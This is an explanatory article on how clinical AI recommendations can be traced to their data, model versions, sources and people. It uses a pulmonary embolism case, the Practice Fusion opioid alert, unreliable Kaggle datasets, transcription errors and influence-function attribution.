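# Tracing the Origins of AI Diagnostic Recommendations in Health Care

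## What it means to trace a clinical recommendation

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or suggestions about diagnosing or treating a particular patient. A recommendation is any output that proposes a diagnosis, test, treatment or level of urgency for that patient. Tracing a recommendation means working back from it to the data, software version, medical sources and people behind it. The record that makes this possible, called its provenance, covers what the recommendation derives from, by which process, when, and under whose responsibility. A recommendation is untraceable if even one of those links cannot be recovered.

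Such software is now common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, and 17% used one to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Monthly users of OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with cited sources, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

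In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her heart rate is 108, her blood oxygen is low, and she had a knee operation three weeks ago. Her blood level of D-dimer, which rises when the body is breaking down clots, is high. An AI assistant in the hospital's electronic health record suggests pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. It proposes a CT angiogram, an X-ray scan that uses dye to make those arteries visible. The doctor orders the scan, which shows no clot. Three weeks later, a colleague reviewing negative scans opens the chart, finds the line "AI suggestion accepted", and asks why the assistant made that suggestion.

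The suggestion may well have been sound, since many doctors would have ordered the same scan unprompted based on those findings. But the reviewer can't tell whether the suggestion came from the operation and the blood test, from an outdated guideline, or from another patient's result filed in the wrong chart.

### Rules, risk scores and language models

How far the reviewer can trace a recommendation depends on the kind of software. The oldest kind applies fixed rules. Medical societies publish guidelines as text, and clinicians and programmers translate them into conditions that a computer can check. A rule for this case might suggest a CT angiogram if the heart rate is above 100, the patient had surgery in the past four weeks and the D-dimer is high. The reviewer can look up that rule and confirm that the patient's chart meets all three conditions. *An auditable and source-verified framework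 for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) calls such systems intrinsically auditable for this reason.

The origin of a rule is often harder to trace than the path from the patient to the recommendation. Seneviratne, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations*, point out that when people encode a guideline, they often leave out the underlying studies and the specifics of the evidence. The reviewer learns that the threshold was 100 but may never learn who chose it or on what evidence.

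Predictive models work differently: they turn patterns in past patients' data into a risk score for a new one. ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health-record systems in 2024. In a simple model of this kind, logistic regression, the software multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a probability:

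*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the patient's total is −1.0. Her risk is then 27%, and a system that alerts above 20% raises an alert. A month later the vendor updates the model, reducing the weight for recent surgery by 0.5 and changing nothing else. The same patient's total is now −1.5 and her risk is 18%, so the system raises no alert. A reviewer who ran today's version on her chart would conclude that the alert could not have happened. Running the old version on her data as they stood at the time of the alert gives 27% again. Larger models have millions of weights, but their scores can also be recovered if the inputs and the exact model version are kept.

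*Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* (Curcin, 2016) separates replicability, which is repeating a result with identical tools on the original data, from traceability, which is an unbroken record of everything that happened to the data. A hospital can replicate a risk score perfectly without knowing whose records shaped the model's weights.

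Language models are the hardest to trace. They produce text piece by piece from weights that reflect patterns in an enormous body of writing, so the reviewer has no rule about pulmonary embolism to look up. A hospital that kept the weights, the instructions and the chart text could run the model again, but many systems choose among likely words partly at random, so a second run might put pneumonia at the top. Even an identical second answer would not explain why the model produced the first.

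A recommendation takes more steps to trace when an agent produces it. An agent is a program in which a language model's output determines the next step, such as searching the chart, calling a risk model or fetching a guideline. One suggestion can then depend on a dozen model calls, each using the output of the one before. The assistant in the case is a simpler version. Before it answers, it fetches passages from a library of guidelines, a step called retrieval.

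### Four things that people confuse

When the reviewer asks the IT department where the suggestion came from, they could get several kinds of answer, most of which would not establish its provenance.

The suggestion's provenance would be a short record, stored with it, of the model version, the chart entries and guideline edition it used, the time, and the department responsible. The hospital could have this whole record and still lack a log of who opened the suggestion, an account of which finding influenced it most, and any reference on the doctor's screen.

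An audit log is a time-ordered record of events in a system. In this case it might show that the doctor logged on at 14:02, opened the chart at 14:03, received a message at 14:05 and placed an order at 14:09. An investigator could work out from these entries that the doctor had four minutes to consider the suggestion, but not which model produced it, on what evidence or for what reason. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, observe that the audit logs of health-record systems do not capture the use of AI models, and they designed their MedLog protocol to fill this gap.

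Health record standards separate provenance from audit. FHIR, the widely used standard for exchanging records as structured pieces of data called resources, has a resource for each. HL7, the body that maintains FHIR, describes a Provenance resource as an assertion about the context in which someone obtained a piece of information. The application that creates or changes the information prepares this resource. An AuditEvent resource is created as events occur, often by the system that responds to the request. A doctor who reads forty chart entries before ordering a scan may leave forty audit entries, while the provenance of the order would point only to the few chart entries that led to it. Security staff review audit logs within hours or days and may later purge them, whereas provenance ought to last as long as the recommendation does.

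An explanation describes how parts of the input pushed the output one way or the other. For example, a bar chart beside a risk score might show that the D-dimer added most to the score and the heart rate added a little. If the chart disappears when the doctor closes the window, the hospital has had an explanation but kept no version number, log entry or source. Alu and Oluwadare, drawing on earlier work, treat explainability as only one route to transparency, alongside documentation of datasets and algorithms.

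A citation names a published source beside a claim, but whether the source supports the claim is a separate question from whether the model used it. A doctor who types symptoms into a chatbot on a phone may get a working link to a guideline on pulmonary embolism. The hospital has no record of the exchange, including which model was used and what the doctor typed, and the answer need not indicate which symptom mattered. The model may not have used the guideline either, because some systems, as Alu and Oluwadare describe, attach evidence to an answer after the reasoning is over.

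### The PROV model

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the origin of anything with three building blocks:

- An **entity** is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a blood result, a guideline edition or a suggestion on a screen.
- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities, such as one run of a model.
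- An **agent** bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. People, organisations and running software all qualify.

The relations that connect entities, activities and agents are in the past tense because a provenance record describes what happened, not what should happen. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an entity *was attributed to* an agent. Attribution is shorthand for saying that the agent was responsible for the activity that generated the entity.

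W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives a worked example in which a blogger, Betty, notices an apparent error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She uses the record of how the chart was made to trace it back to a drawing step, which used a table of regional totals, and then traces the table back to an aggregation step, which used a government dataset and a list of regions. Derek, who works for a chart company, was involved in both steps. Betty now knows where the mistake could have been introduced and whom to ask about it.

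The same notation fits the hospital case:

- The suggestion *was generated by* the model call at 14:05.
- The model call *used* a particular model version, an extract of the chart and two guideline passages.
- The suggestion *was attributed to* the assistant, which *acted on behalf of* the hospital.

Hospitals need not invent a format for this, because HL7 has mapped all the parts of FHIR's Provenance resource to PROV.

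Because an entity has "fixed aspects," a guideline that is revised every year counts as several entities, one for each edition. The same is true of a model that its vendor updates, so a record that includes the assistant's name but not its version refers to a model that may have changed since.

PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but nobody would normally say the picture derives from it. Derivation requires influence, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish it. This is easy for a fixed rule, because the rule's three conditions are the influence. With the assistant, the hospital can record with certainty that the model call used two guideline passages, but a log of inputs can't show whether the suggestion derives from them. Much of the difficulty in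 tracing language models lies in determining which inputs influenced the output.

### What the record has to answer

A vocabulary leaves open what to write down. Curcin, Fairweather and colleagues (2017), in *Templates as a method for implementing data provenance in decision support systems*, began with the questions that people would later ask. Their test case was a diagnostic tool from TRANSFoRm, a European research project that ran from 2010 to 2015. The tool worked inside a family doctor's record system and covered 78 conditions. It ranked possible diagnoses by how many of the patient's symptoms and findings, which the team called cues, matched each one. They wanted the provenance record to answer six questions:

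1. Which user started the session that led to a particular recommendation on a particular date?
2. How did the system authenticate that user?
3. Which cues supported the diagnosis?
4. Which sets of clinical evidence did the recommendation rest on?
5. Which patients received a diagnosis from a particular version of the evidence base?
6. Which exact versions of the health-record system and the decision-support tool took part?

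Curcin had earlier published a similar list with more questions about the rules: which rules fire most often for a given set of symptoms, which never fire, and which decisions a particular rule contributed to. The last question, like the one about versions of the evidence base, is about finding the patients affected by a fault. If a rule turns out to be harmful, the hospital has to find everyone it affected, a search that Curcin calls taint analysis.

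The questions about the user, the login and the software versions apply unchanged to the assistant in the case. The question about cues is harder to answer, because a record of the model's input does not show which parts affected its output. The question about rules has no answer. Taint analysis still works for a faulty model version if someone recorded the version at every call. It does not work for a faulty document in the training data, because the hospital cannot identify the answers that document influenced.

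The six questions also don't cover the history of the evidence base itself. Curcin and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people curated TRANSFoRm's evidence by hand, which made it unsuitable for their use cases. Seneviratne and colleagues start with that history, using three questions a clinician might ask about a treatment suggestion: where it comes from, which publications support it, and how recent it is.

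### The chain in the case

Between the medical literature and the patient's scan there are six links, and different people need them for different purposes.

| Link | In the case | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and training data | The edition in the guideline library; the text and patient data that shaped the model | Bedside care: judging whether the evidence is current and fits this patient |
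| Model version | The weights, settings, instructions and connected sources in use at 14:05 | Correcting a fault: finding other patients who received output from the same version |
| Patient data | Heart rate, oxygen, operation and D-dimer as they stood at 14:05 | Bedside care: catching a wrong or missing value before acting on it |
| Model call | One run of the model, with its trigger, input and raw output | Correcting a fault: telling a bad input from a bad model |
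| Display | The words, order and warnings on the doctor's screen | Accountability: establishing what the doctor could have known |
| Clinician's act | The order for the scan, and any reason the doctor gave | Learning: comparing suggestions with decisions and results |

The output of a model call often differs from what the doctor sees on the display, although the two can look the same. For example, the raw output might have listed pneumonia as being as likely as the first diagnosis, while the interface showed only the first. A reviewer who saw only the model call would think the doctor had ignored an alternative, while one who saw only the display would blame the model for leaving it out.

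The purposes also require different information. A doctor with a breathless patient has perhaps a minute, and wants the source, its date and the values behind the suggestion. The team that corrects a fault wants version numbers across thousands of patients and has little use for any single explanation. To learn whether the assistant helps, the hospital needs the suggestions doctors rejected as well as those they followed, and each patient's eventual diagnosis.

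Curcin and colleagues place the ultimate responsibility for a diagnosis with the person who receives the recommendation and decides what to do with it. They add that knowledge base authors, evidence curators and algorithm authors share in it, so a record has to identify them too. The line in this patient's chart, "AI suggestion accepted", records only the doctor's act and omits the five earlier links in the chain.

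## How origins are lost in data, software and records

A recommendation can lose its origins at any point between the medical literature and the doctor's order. Some of the loss happens inside language models, because training blends many documents into one set of weights. This section covers seven breaks in traceability that happen outside the model, in data, software and records. Most of them affect simple risk scores as easily as the newest AI assistants.

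### A concealed source

Practice Fusion, a software company in San Francisco, gave doctors its electronic health record for free. It earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to build alerts into the record. From July 2016 to the spring of 2019, an alert paid for by a maker of opioid painkillers prompted doctors to assess and treat pain. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) describes how the two companies designed the alert. Practice Fusion accepted this account as true in an agreement that deferred its prosecution. Prosecutors refer to the opioid maker only as Pharma Co. X.

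The alert had three parts. The first asked the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain or repeated scores of 4 or more. The third called for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine options. The menu presented opioid therapy, including the extended-release type that Pharma Co. X sold, as an equal alternative to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. According to its label, the company's leading product was only for severe pain that other treatments could not control. But the menu listed drugs of this type as an option for patients with milder pain and for those who had never taken an opioid.

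Some of the menu's sources were respectable. An official quality measure called for a follow-up plan when a patient is in pain, and most of the treatments came from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But Pharma Co. X's director of online marketing suggested a checkbox for starting an extended-release opioid, and within a week a draft listed these drugs as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in prescribing them, approved the change. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, advised doctors who start opioids for chronic pain to begin with the immediate-release type. Staff at both companies read that guideline while designing the alert but left its advice out.

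Practice Fusion had estimated that the alert would bring Pharma Co. X 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The price of the alert was just under $1 million. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines.

A doctor could have worked out which conditions triggered this alert and looked up the article behind the menu. But nothing in the menu pointed to the marketers who had shaped it, so the doctor could not have found out who paid for it or why long-acting opioids were on the list.

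The alert fired about 230 million times, and doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison alone can't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, since doctors who treat more pain would probably see more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. Prosecutors reconstructed the alert's origin from internal emails, which no hospital reviewer would have had. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle this and other claims. Its admissions cover the opioid alert, but the government's claims about thirteen other sponsored alerts remain allegations.

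### Training data of unknown origin

In the Practice Fusion case, somebody knew where the alert came from, but with some prediction models, perhaps nobody who built or used them ever knew where the data came from.

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share data and practise analysing them. They checked each against nine questions about data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the lead author's university. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how it was collected. The team found 125 published studies that had used these datasets to build prediction models. An earlier version of the paper counted 124, the figure that Ahmed,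 Dusanic and colleagues (2026) repeat in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*.

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Real hospital data are usually full of gaps. This is good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish who made the data or whether some of the patients are real. Gibson and colleagues conclude only that nobody can verify the datasets' authenticity, which they consider reason enough to keep the data out of research and practice.

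Duplicates cause trouble even in genuine data. Suppose a model is right about 70% of patients it has never seen, and about every patient whose exact copy was in its training data. If 30% of the patients in the test are copies, its measured accuracy is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%

which is nine points too high. An analyst can find identical rows easily enough. But two rows with the same age, sex and blood sugar might be one patient entered twice or two patients who happen to match, and only the original source can settle which.

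Some researchers supplied their own origin for the stroke data. Retraction Watch found papers that attributed it to clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers and electronic health records from McKinsey, a consulting firm. When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, challenged one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the paper because its authors could not provide information about the data's provenance or accuracy. Barnett describes a "laundering effect" in which 86 review articles cite the models, and few people who read a review go back to check the data. Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026, according to QUT.

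Kaggle responded that it relies on users to describe where data come from, that synthetic data are allowed on the site, and that such datasets are for testing and development, not medical decisions. By this account, the harm arose when researchers treated these datasets as patient data. Better labels on the website would help, but a journal could also have asked which hospital the data came from.

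Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had entered clinical practice. According to Retraction Watch, one research team planned to use its model at a hospital in Indonesia, another claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These statements show how the models could reach patients, but not how many patients received a prediction. Another 11 models became computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online when The Medical Republic published *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

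A hospital that used one of these calculators could trace a score back only to a file that someone had uploaded to a website. No reviewer could establish whether the people in the file were real or resembled the patient.

### An unknown version

A vendor or hospital can change any part of a model version without changing the product's name on the screen. Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, point out that clinical language models are rarely static, because guidelines, note templates and patient populations all change. They propose that developers track versions of the data, code and model separately and give each item its own hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

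New weights are the most obvious change, but smaller edits can matter as much. A vendor might change the hidden instructions sent to the model with every question from "list the most likely diagnoses" to "list the most dangerous diagnosis first". Pulmonary embolism could then move from third place to first. Or a hospital might lower the threshold for a risk alert from 20% to 15%. A patient with a risk score of 18% would then trigger an alert, though the same score would not have done so the day before. An investigator who compared the model files from before and after either change would find them identical.

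A dated list of changes can solve much of this. Suppose that in one quarter the vendor replaces the weights once and edits the instructions three times, while the hospital changes the threshold once and updates its guideline library three times. These eight changes produce nine successive configurations, and with the list, the time of a model call is enough to identify which one was in use.

This method fails when updates are released gradually. Nabla, a company whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, releases each major update to a percentage of users first, according to its *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation*. This is sensible because a fault in the new version reaches fewer patients. But two doctors in neighbouring rooms may be using different models at the same time, so the hospital also needs to know which user had which version.

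Differences between software versions can affect a diagnosis. Nabla's paper includes an example score sheet comparing notes from a candidate version with notes from the current one. The candidate was better at reporting all the patient's symptoms, winning 41% of comparisons and losing 23%, but worse at recording which symptoms the patient did not have, winning 6% and losing 13%. For a breathless patient, "no leg swelling" is useful because a swollen leg can be a sign of a clot. If the phrase is missing from a note, the reviewer can't tell whether nobody asked about the leg or the new version left out the answer.

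Faults in decision support can go unnoticed for a long time, so the relevant change may be months old by the time somebody asks about it. The vendor can still identify the version if it kept every release and a list of who received each one. If it overwrote the old instructions with the new ones, the old version may be lost.

### Inputs that changed afterwards

A patient's chart also changes after the model has read it. Suppose that, in the case of the breathless patient, the laboratory had swapped two people's blood samples. At 14:05 the assistant read a D-dimer of 2,400 nanograms per millilitre, far above the usual cut-off of 500. At 16:30 the laboratory noticed the mistake and corrected the result to 310. That evening a letter arrived from the hospital that had operated on her knee, and a clerk added to the chart that since the operation she had been taking a blood thinner, which makes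 a clot less likely.

| Chart entry | Time it describes | Time the system stored it | Time the system replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer 2,400 | 3 March, 13:20 | 3 March, 13:50 | 3 March, 16:30 |
| D-dimer 310 | 3 March, 13:20 | 3 March, 16:30 | Still current |
| Takes a blood thinner | From 10 February | 3 March, 18:10 | Still current |

To reconstruct what the assistant could have read at 14:05, the reviewer selects the entries that the system had stored by then and had not yet replaced. Only the first row qualifies. It lists a high D-dimer and doesn't mention a blood thinner, so pulmonary embolism was a reasonable suggestion. To find out what was true of the patient at 14:05, the reviewer takes the current entries that cover that time, which list a normal D-dimer and a blood thinner.

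Many questions about blame depend on the difference between those two answers, and a reviewer can't get both from a chart that records only one kind of time. If the chart has only the time that each entry describes, the reviewer finds a normal result from 13:20 and a drug started in February, and concludes that the assistant ignored them. If it has only the time that each entry was stored, the blood thinner seems to start at 18:10, after the scan, and the reviewer doesn't realize that the doctor lacked important information. Database designers call these two times valid time and transaction time, and a table that has both is bitemporal.

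Rerunning the right version of the assistant on today's chart would test it on a patient with a normal D-dimer. If the software replaced 2,400 with 310 and kept no history, the old value is lost unless it is still in the laboratory's own system or in a log of the model's input.

### An unknown caller

The designers of TRANSFoRm, the European diagnostic tool for family doctors, began their list of questions with who or what started a model call. A common way of connecting software makes this hard to determine.

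When a doctor asks for a suggestion, the health record software may log on to the model's server with a service account, a username that belongs to a program instead of a person. The server then records the same username for every request from the hospital. The health record software can identify the doctor, but it doesn't send that information to the server.

An investigator can try to match the two logs by time. Suppose the service account makes ten calls a minute and the two systems' clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds. A click at 14:05:00 could then correspond to any of about ten calls made between 14:04:30 and 14:05:30. A patient identifier in the server's log would probably narrow them to one, although in a busy emergency department a nurse and two doctors may have the same chart open.

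A model's caller may also be an AI agent rather than a person. A triage agent might request a patient's history from a summarising agent, which in turn calls a risk model. The risk model's log would contain only the name of the summarising agent. An investigator could not tell from this log whether the request began with a doctor asking about a clot, a nurse opening a triage form, or a scheduled job going through every chart in the department.

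Whether a doctor asked the assistant about a clot or received an unprompted alert affects how the hospital judges both the doctor and the software. A doctor who asks whether a patient has a clot already suspects one, so the assistant's agreement adds little. An unprompted alert may be why the doctor considered a clot at all. If the hospital can't tell these cases apart, it will also misjudge how often the assistant changes decisions.

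PROV's relation *acted on behalf of* can describe such chains, but somebody has to record it at each step. One way is to create an identifier when the doctor clicks and pass it with every later call. If nobody recorded the links during the calls, an investigator can usually do no better than match the calls by time.

### Output filed as fact

The gaps described so far make it hard to trace a recommendation back to its source. A recommendation can also enter the patient's chart, where the next reader may mistake it for a clinician's observation.

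*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited by letter to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. He thought it was a clerical error until a nurse looked through his notes with him at a routine blood test. He then requested his full records and found an entry "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests summaries and diagnostic codes for documents sent to a doctor's practice.

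The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with doses, but didn't mention tonsillitis. The address on the source document was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". That looks like text from a sample document, but Nolan does not establish where it came from, and Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions.

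A National Health Service (NHS) representative called the incident a one-off human error. A staff member had noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and accidentally saved the original version. This explains how the false summary got into the record but not why the software produced it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

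People could trace the false diagnosis only because its entry was labelled "generated by Annie AI". The label stayed with the entry but did not carry over to its consequences, which presumably included the invitation. A diagnostic code looks the same whether a specialist or a program proposed it, unless the record has a tag that marks AI-written data. The same could happen to the patient in the emergency department. If "possible pulmonary embolism" was added to her problem list and stayed there after the negative scan, an assistant might read it a year later as a history of clots and recommend another scan.

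Correct predictions can also distort the record. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated what happens when hospitals deploy models that change how doctors treat patients. The simulation used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to *How Does Predictive AI Impact Healthcare*. The models were meant to help doctors prevent outcomes such as kidney damage and death.

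Suppose 100 patients have test results that often precede kidney damage, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. A model flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only 10 develop it. A new model trained on the hospital's records of these patients will estimate the risk at 10% and may not flag similar patients. If doctors then stop treating such patients early, the number of cases will rise back towards 40. A separate model that predicts death from the same test results will also become inaccurate, because patients who have them now survive more often.

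Predictive models can lose accuracy whenever a model influences care and someone later trains or adjusts that model or another on the results. Vaid calls this "a model-eat-model world" in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* and recommends that hospitals track which patients were affected by predictions. In a simulation, the amount of accuracy lost depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on predictions and how well the treatment works, so it can't be used to measure the loss in a hospital's own models.

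Models can also get worse because patients' characteristics change. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in health care, cites a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records and found a gradual decline of this kind over two and a half years. A hospital that doesn't know which patients received a prediction will struggle to tell this drift from the effect of its own models. The difference matters because retraining on recent records is a reasonable response to a changed population, but it causes the problem in the kidney example.

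### A destroyed original

Software that turns a recorded consultation into a note creates evidence that later recommendations may rely on. If the recording no longer exists, nobody can check the note against what the patient said.

Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, investigated Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, for the Associated Press. Whisper sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. In one study they describe, researchers found 187 such inventions in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, or roughly one in 70. One transcript contained a non-existent medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics". More than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool erased the audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons".

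Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of medical consultations and improved it to suppress invented text. It also described a check that splits each note into single facts and uses a language model to compare them with the transcript and other information about the patient. This check can catch a note that departs from the transcript, but it is less likely to catch an error in the transcript itself. If the transcript contains a medicine the patient never mentioned, a note that repeats it may well pass.

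Nabla said that it had processed nine million consultations and that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue. The lack of such reports is weak evidence about small errors. Doctors review each note soon after the visit, and many would notice a bizarre sentence, but they would be less likely to notice a plausible error, such as a cough recorded as lasting two weeks instead of one. Without the audio, they can check the note only against their memory.

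Baudelaire (2023), in *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features*, which he last updated in April 2024, stated that Nabla retained no audio. By October 2024, the company had changed its policy to let clinicians store the recording of a particular consultation if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. According to Nabla's current security page, the company still stores no audio by default and keeps notes for 14 days, a period clients can adjust.

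Under the 2024 policy, transcripts were also deleted from the live system after 14 days by default, and the backups expired 7 days later. In the case of the breathless patient, the colleague opened the chart three weeks after the scan. If such a tool had written the patient's emergency note, the last copy of the transcript would have expired at about that time.

There are serious reasons for deleting recordings. Nabla argues that storing every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* offers clinicians model wording for a promise to delete the recording once they have checked the notes. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer, warns that keeping too much AI material creates its own exposure in litigation.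 A hospital may reasonably accept these arguments, but it then has to rely on the clinician's check, because nobody can compare the notes with the recording after it is deleted.

### Repair or prevention

Repairing a break depends mostly on whether a second copy of the missing information survives and whether the investigator can access it.

| Break | Question left open | Can anyone repair it afterwards? |
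|---|---|---|
| Concealed source | Who paid for the advice or shaped it? | Sometimes, if investigators can obtain the companies' correspondence |
| Training data of unknown origin | Did the people in the data exist, and do they resemble this patient? | Rarely; the original collector would have to produce records. Retraining on known data helps only future patients |
| Unknown version | Which weights, instructions, thresholds and sources were in use? | Yes, if the vendor and hospital kept every version and a list of who had which |
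| Changed inputs | What did the model read at the time? | Yes, if the health record, the laboratory or a log kept the old values |
| Unknown caller | Which person or program asked? | Partly, by matching times and patients; a shared identifier has to exist from the start |
| Output filed as fact | Did a clinician observe this, or did a model produce it? | For a single entry, often, if a label or the source document survives. For copies and models trained on them, prevention is the only dependable course |
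| Destroyed original | What did the patient actually say? | No; it is only preventable |

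## Why a language model cannot say where its answer came from

If the hospital in the case of the breathless patient had avoided every break described so far, it would know which model version ran at 14:05, what the chart contained then and who asked. The colleague who opens the chart three weeks later could still ask why the model linked those findings to a clot, and which books or articles that link came from.

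### What training leaves in the weights

A language model starts with random weights. During training, software feeds it a piece of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software then computes an error, called the loss, which is high if the model gave the actual next word a low probability. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss. A sentence from a surgical textbook about clots after knee operations might lower one weight by 0.0001 and raise another by 0.0003. The next text, perhaps a recipe or a court judgment, changes many of the same weights again.

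At the end of training, each weight equals its starting value plus the sum of all its nudges. The finished model contains only this total, so no weight belongs to the textbook alone. Even a complete list of the nudges would not show what the textbook contributed, because the size of each nudge depends on how earlier texts had already changed the weights. The same sentence would have changed them differently if it had come up a month earlier.

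A model can still name a source, because names are text too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The likely reason, based on the model's internal activity, is that a familiar name weakens the patterns that normally lead to a reply such as "I cannot confidently name a paper", whether or not the model can supply a correct title. An assistant that names a guideline without retrieving it could make the same kind of mistake.

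### Estimating which documents mattered

Training-data attribution tries to recover the lost link by estimating which training examples most influenced an output. The ideal test would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the output changes. That takes a full training run for each document, so researchers use a shortcut from statistics, the influence function. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula for a training document *z* and an output *z′*, which in simplified notation is

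*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

- **∇*L*(*z*)** is the gradient of the loss on the training document. It lists, for every weight, how fast that loss would rise if the weight increased, and so which weights the document pulls on and in which direction.
- **∇*L*(*z′*)** is the same list for the output under investigation.
- ***H*** is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. It measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, turns the document's pull into an estimate of how the weights would shift without it.

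A positive score means that removing the document would make the output less likely, so the document supported it.

A model with only one weight, *w*, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The weight is the model's estimate of the percentage of patients like this one who have a clot. Nine training documents give the figure as 20 and one gives it as 70. The loss on each document is (*w* − figure)², so training sets *w* to the average, 25. An investigator wants to know which documents support the statement that the risk is 35%.

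The gradient for the outlying document is 2 × (25 − 70) = −90, and the gradient for the statement is 2 × (25 − 35) = −20. The Hessian is 2, so its inverse is ½. The outlier's score is −20 × ½ × −90 = 900, while each of the other nine documents scores −20 × ½ × 10 = −100. Dividing a document's score by the number of documents gives the predicted change in the loss on the statement from removing that document, which is +90 for the outlier and −10 for each of the others. Retraining without the outlier moves *w* to 20 and raises that loss by 125, from 100 to 225. The formula correctly gives the outlier the largest score but underestimates its effect, because it extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the document's importance to its complete removal.

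In a real model, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is a table of 49 quintillion numbers, which is too large to store, let alone invert. The simplest practical method ignores the Hessian and compares only gradients. Others, such as K-FAC and TrackStar, approximate it, which takes an extra pass through the training data. The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 hours of processor time on graphics processors, the chips that run such models, although their models were far smaller than a commercial assistant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 processor hours to check its attributions by retraining.

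The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss further, and developers usually stop before that. Removing documents one at a time misses their combined effect. If 500 textbooks state that surgery raises the risk of a clot, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each would score close to zero even though the model learned the fact from them together.

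Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether documents with high influence scores are the relevant ones. They used facts that link two names, such as Paris being the capital of France. They trained one model on Wikipedia and a second on Wikipedia without the sentences that mentioned both names. For rarer names, they removed every sentence that mentioned either one. The first model got 261 facts right that the second got wrong, which suggests that the missing sentences mattered. But when they ranked sentences by influence for these facts, only 19% of the top ten contained both names, while 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method did much better on grammar. For one construction, up to 86% of the top-ranked sentences contained it.

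The same experiment shows how widely a model's knowledge is spread. By the paper's figures, the first model got about 660 of the facts in its training data right, and the second, trained without the sentences that stated those facts, still got about 400 of them right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the second model could infer some facts from related text. In either case, there is often no single document behind an answer for an investigator to find.

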